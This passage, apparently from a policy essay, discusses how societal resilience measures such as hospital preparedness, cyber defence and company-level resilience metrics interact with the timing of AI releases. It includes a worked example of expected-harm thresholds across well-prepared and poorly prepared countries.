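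Societal defences might ease this problem a little. If hospitals could prepare in two months instead of six, a company would lose less business by waiting for them, and would be less likely to break its safety promise by ending the delay early. However, the general release would also come four months sooner.

Spending on defence remains small beside spending on AI itself. The $1 billion in subsidised access that OpenAI promised defenders is about 3% of the $30 billion it was reportedly trying to raise in September. The comparison is rough, because subsidised access costs a company less than its list price and investors' money pays for more than research. Companies have a reason to spend too little on defence because, as Bengio and colleagues argue, the benefits of resilience are so widely spread that whoever pays for it gets only a small part of them. A company that pays to patch a widely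 used program, for example, protects its competitors' customers as well as its own.

### Adapting to AI, and measuring who is ready

Much of the current talk about societal resilience follows *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues. According to Gandhi and colleagues' summary, Bernardi's team argues that controlling what AI models can do will become less effective over time, because training gets cheaper and other developers will release powerful systems without safeguards. They say society should therefore also look for ways to intervene at each step between a dangerous capability and the harm it causes. One of their recommendations is AI-enhanced cyber defence.

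This is an argument for preparing for AI that nobody managed to stop, and it applies equally whether or not someone wants to slow frontier development. But a company could easily use it as an excuse, saying that if dangerous AI is coming anyway, the rest of society should get ready and leave developers alone.

In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) warn that technology companies have used the word "resilience" to promote their philanthropy and to oppose regulation. They think this language could make technological change seem inevitable and shift responsibility to people who had no part in building the technology. They still think resilience is worth measuring, and they adapt Gandhi and colleagues' country-level framework to companies that deploy AI agents.

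| | What to measure in a country | What to measure in a company |
|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerability** | Reliance on digital services, the population's health | How widely people use its agents, and whether critical infrastructure depends on them |
| **Coping capacity** | Emergency services, medical stockpiles, how many users install patches | Tools that help customers notice failures, and support during an incident |
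| **Adaptive capacity** | Protected infrastructure, screening of DNA orders, training | Limits on using agents in critical areas, tests for weaknesses, openness about failures |

Under this scheme, a company can strengthen and weaken society at the same time. Selling a bank an agent that finds software flaws improves the bank's defences but also gives it another system that can fail. A company that reports only the first effect would look better than it should. The scheme is about how companies deploy AI, so a company could also do well on it while racing to build its next model.

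The country framework could affect speed more directly. Gandhi and colleagues want developers to consider a society's preparedness when they assess a model before release, since most assessments now focus on the model itself. This is sensible, because the same model could do far more damage in a country with weak hospitals and unpatched networks. But developers could also use it to argue that good defences make a model safe enough to release.

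Suppose a developer will accept an expected harm of 10 in any country, and misuse of its model would do damage of 250 in a well-prepared country and 500 in a poorly prepared one. A 4% chance of misuse would be acceptable in the well-prepared country, but in the other it would bring an expected harm of 20, twice the developer's limit. Keeping the model out of the poorly prepared country might not protect people there, because a disease or a computer worm can cross borders.

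A developer that judged its models by the worst-prepared country would instead have to keep the chance of misuse below 2%, or help that country improve its defences before release. Better defences would still speed up release, but only once the people most exposed to the danger had them. The developer would also need figures that mostly don't exist yet. When Gandhi and colleagues tried their framework on Australia, they found a useful international index of health security, but no cybersecurity index detailed enough to use.
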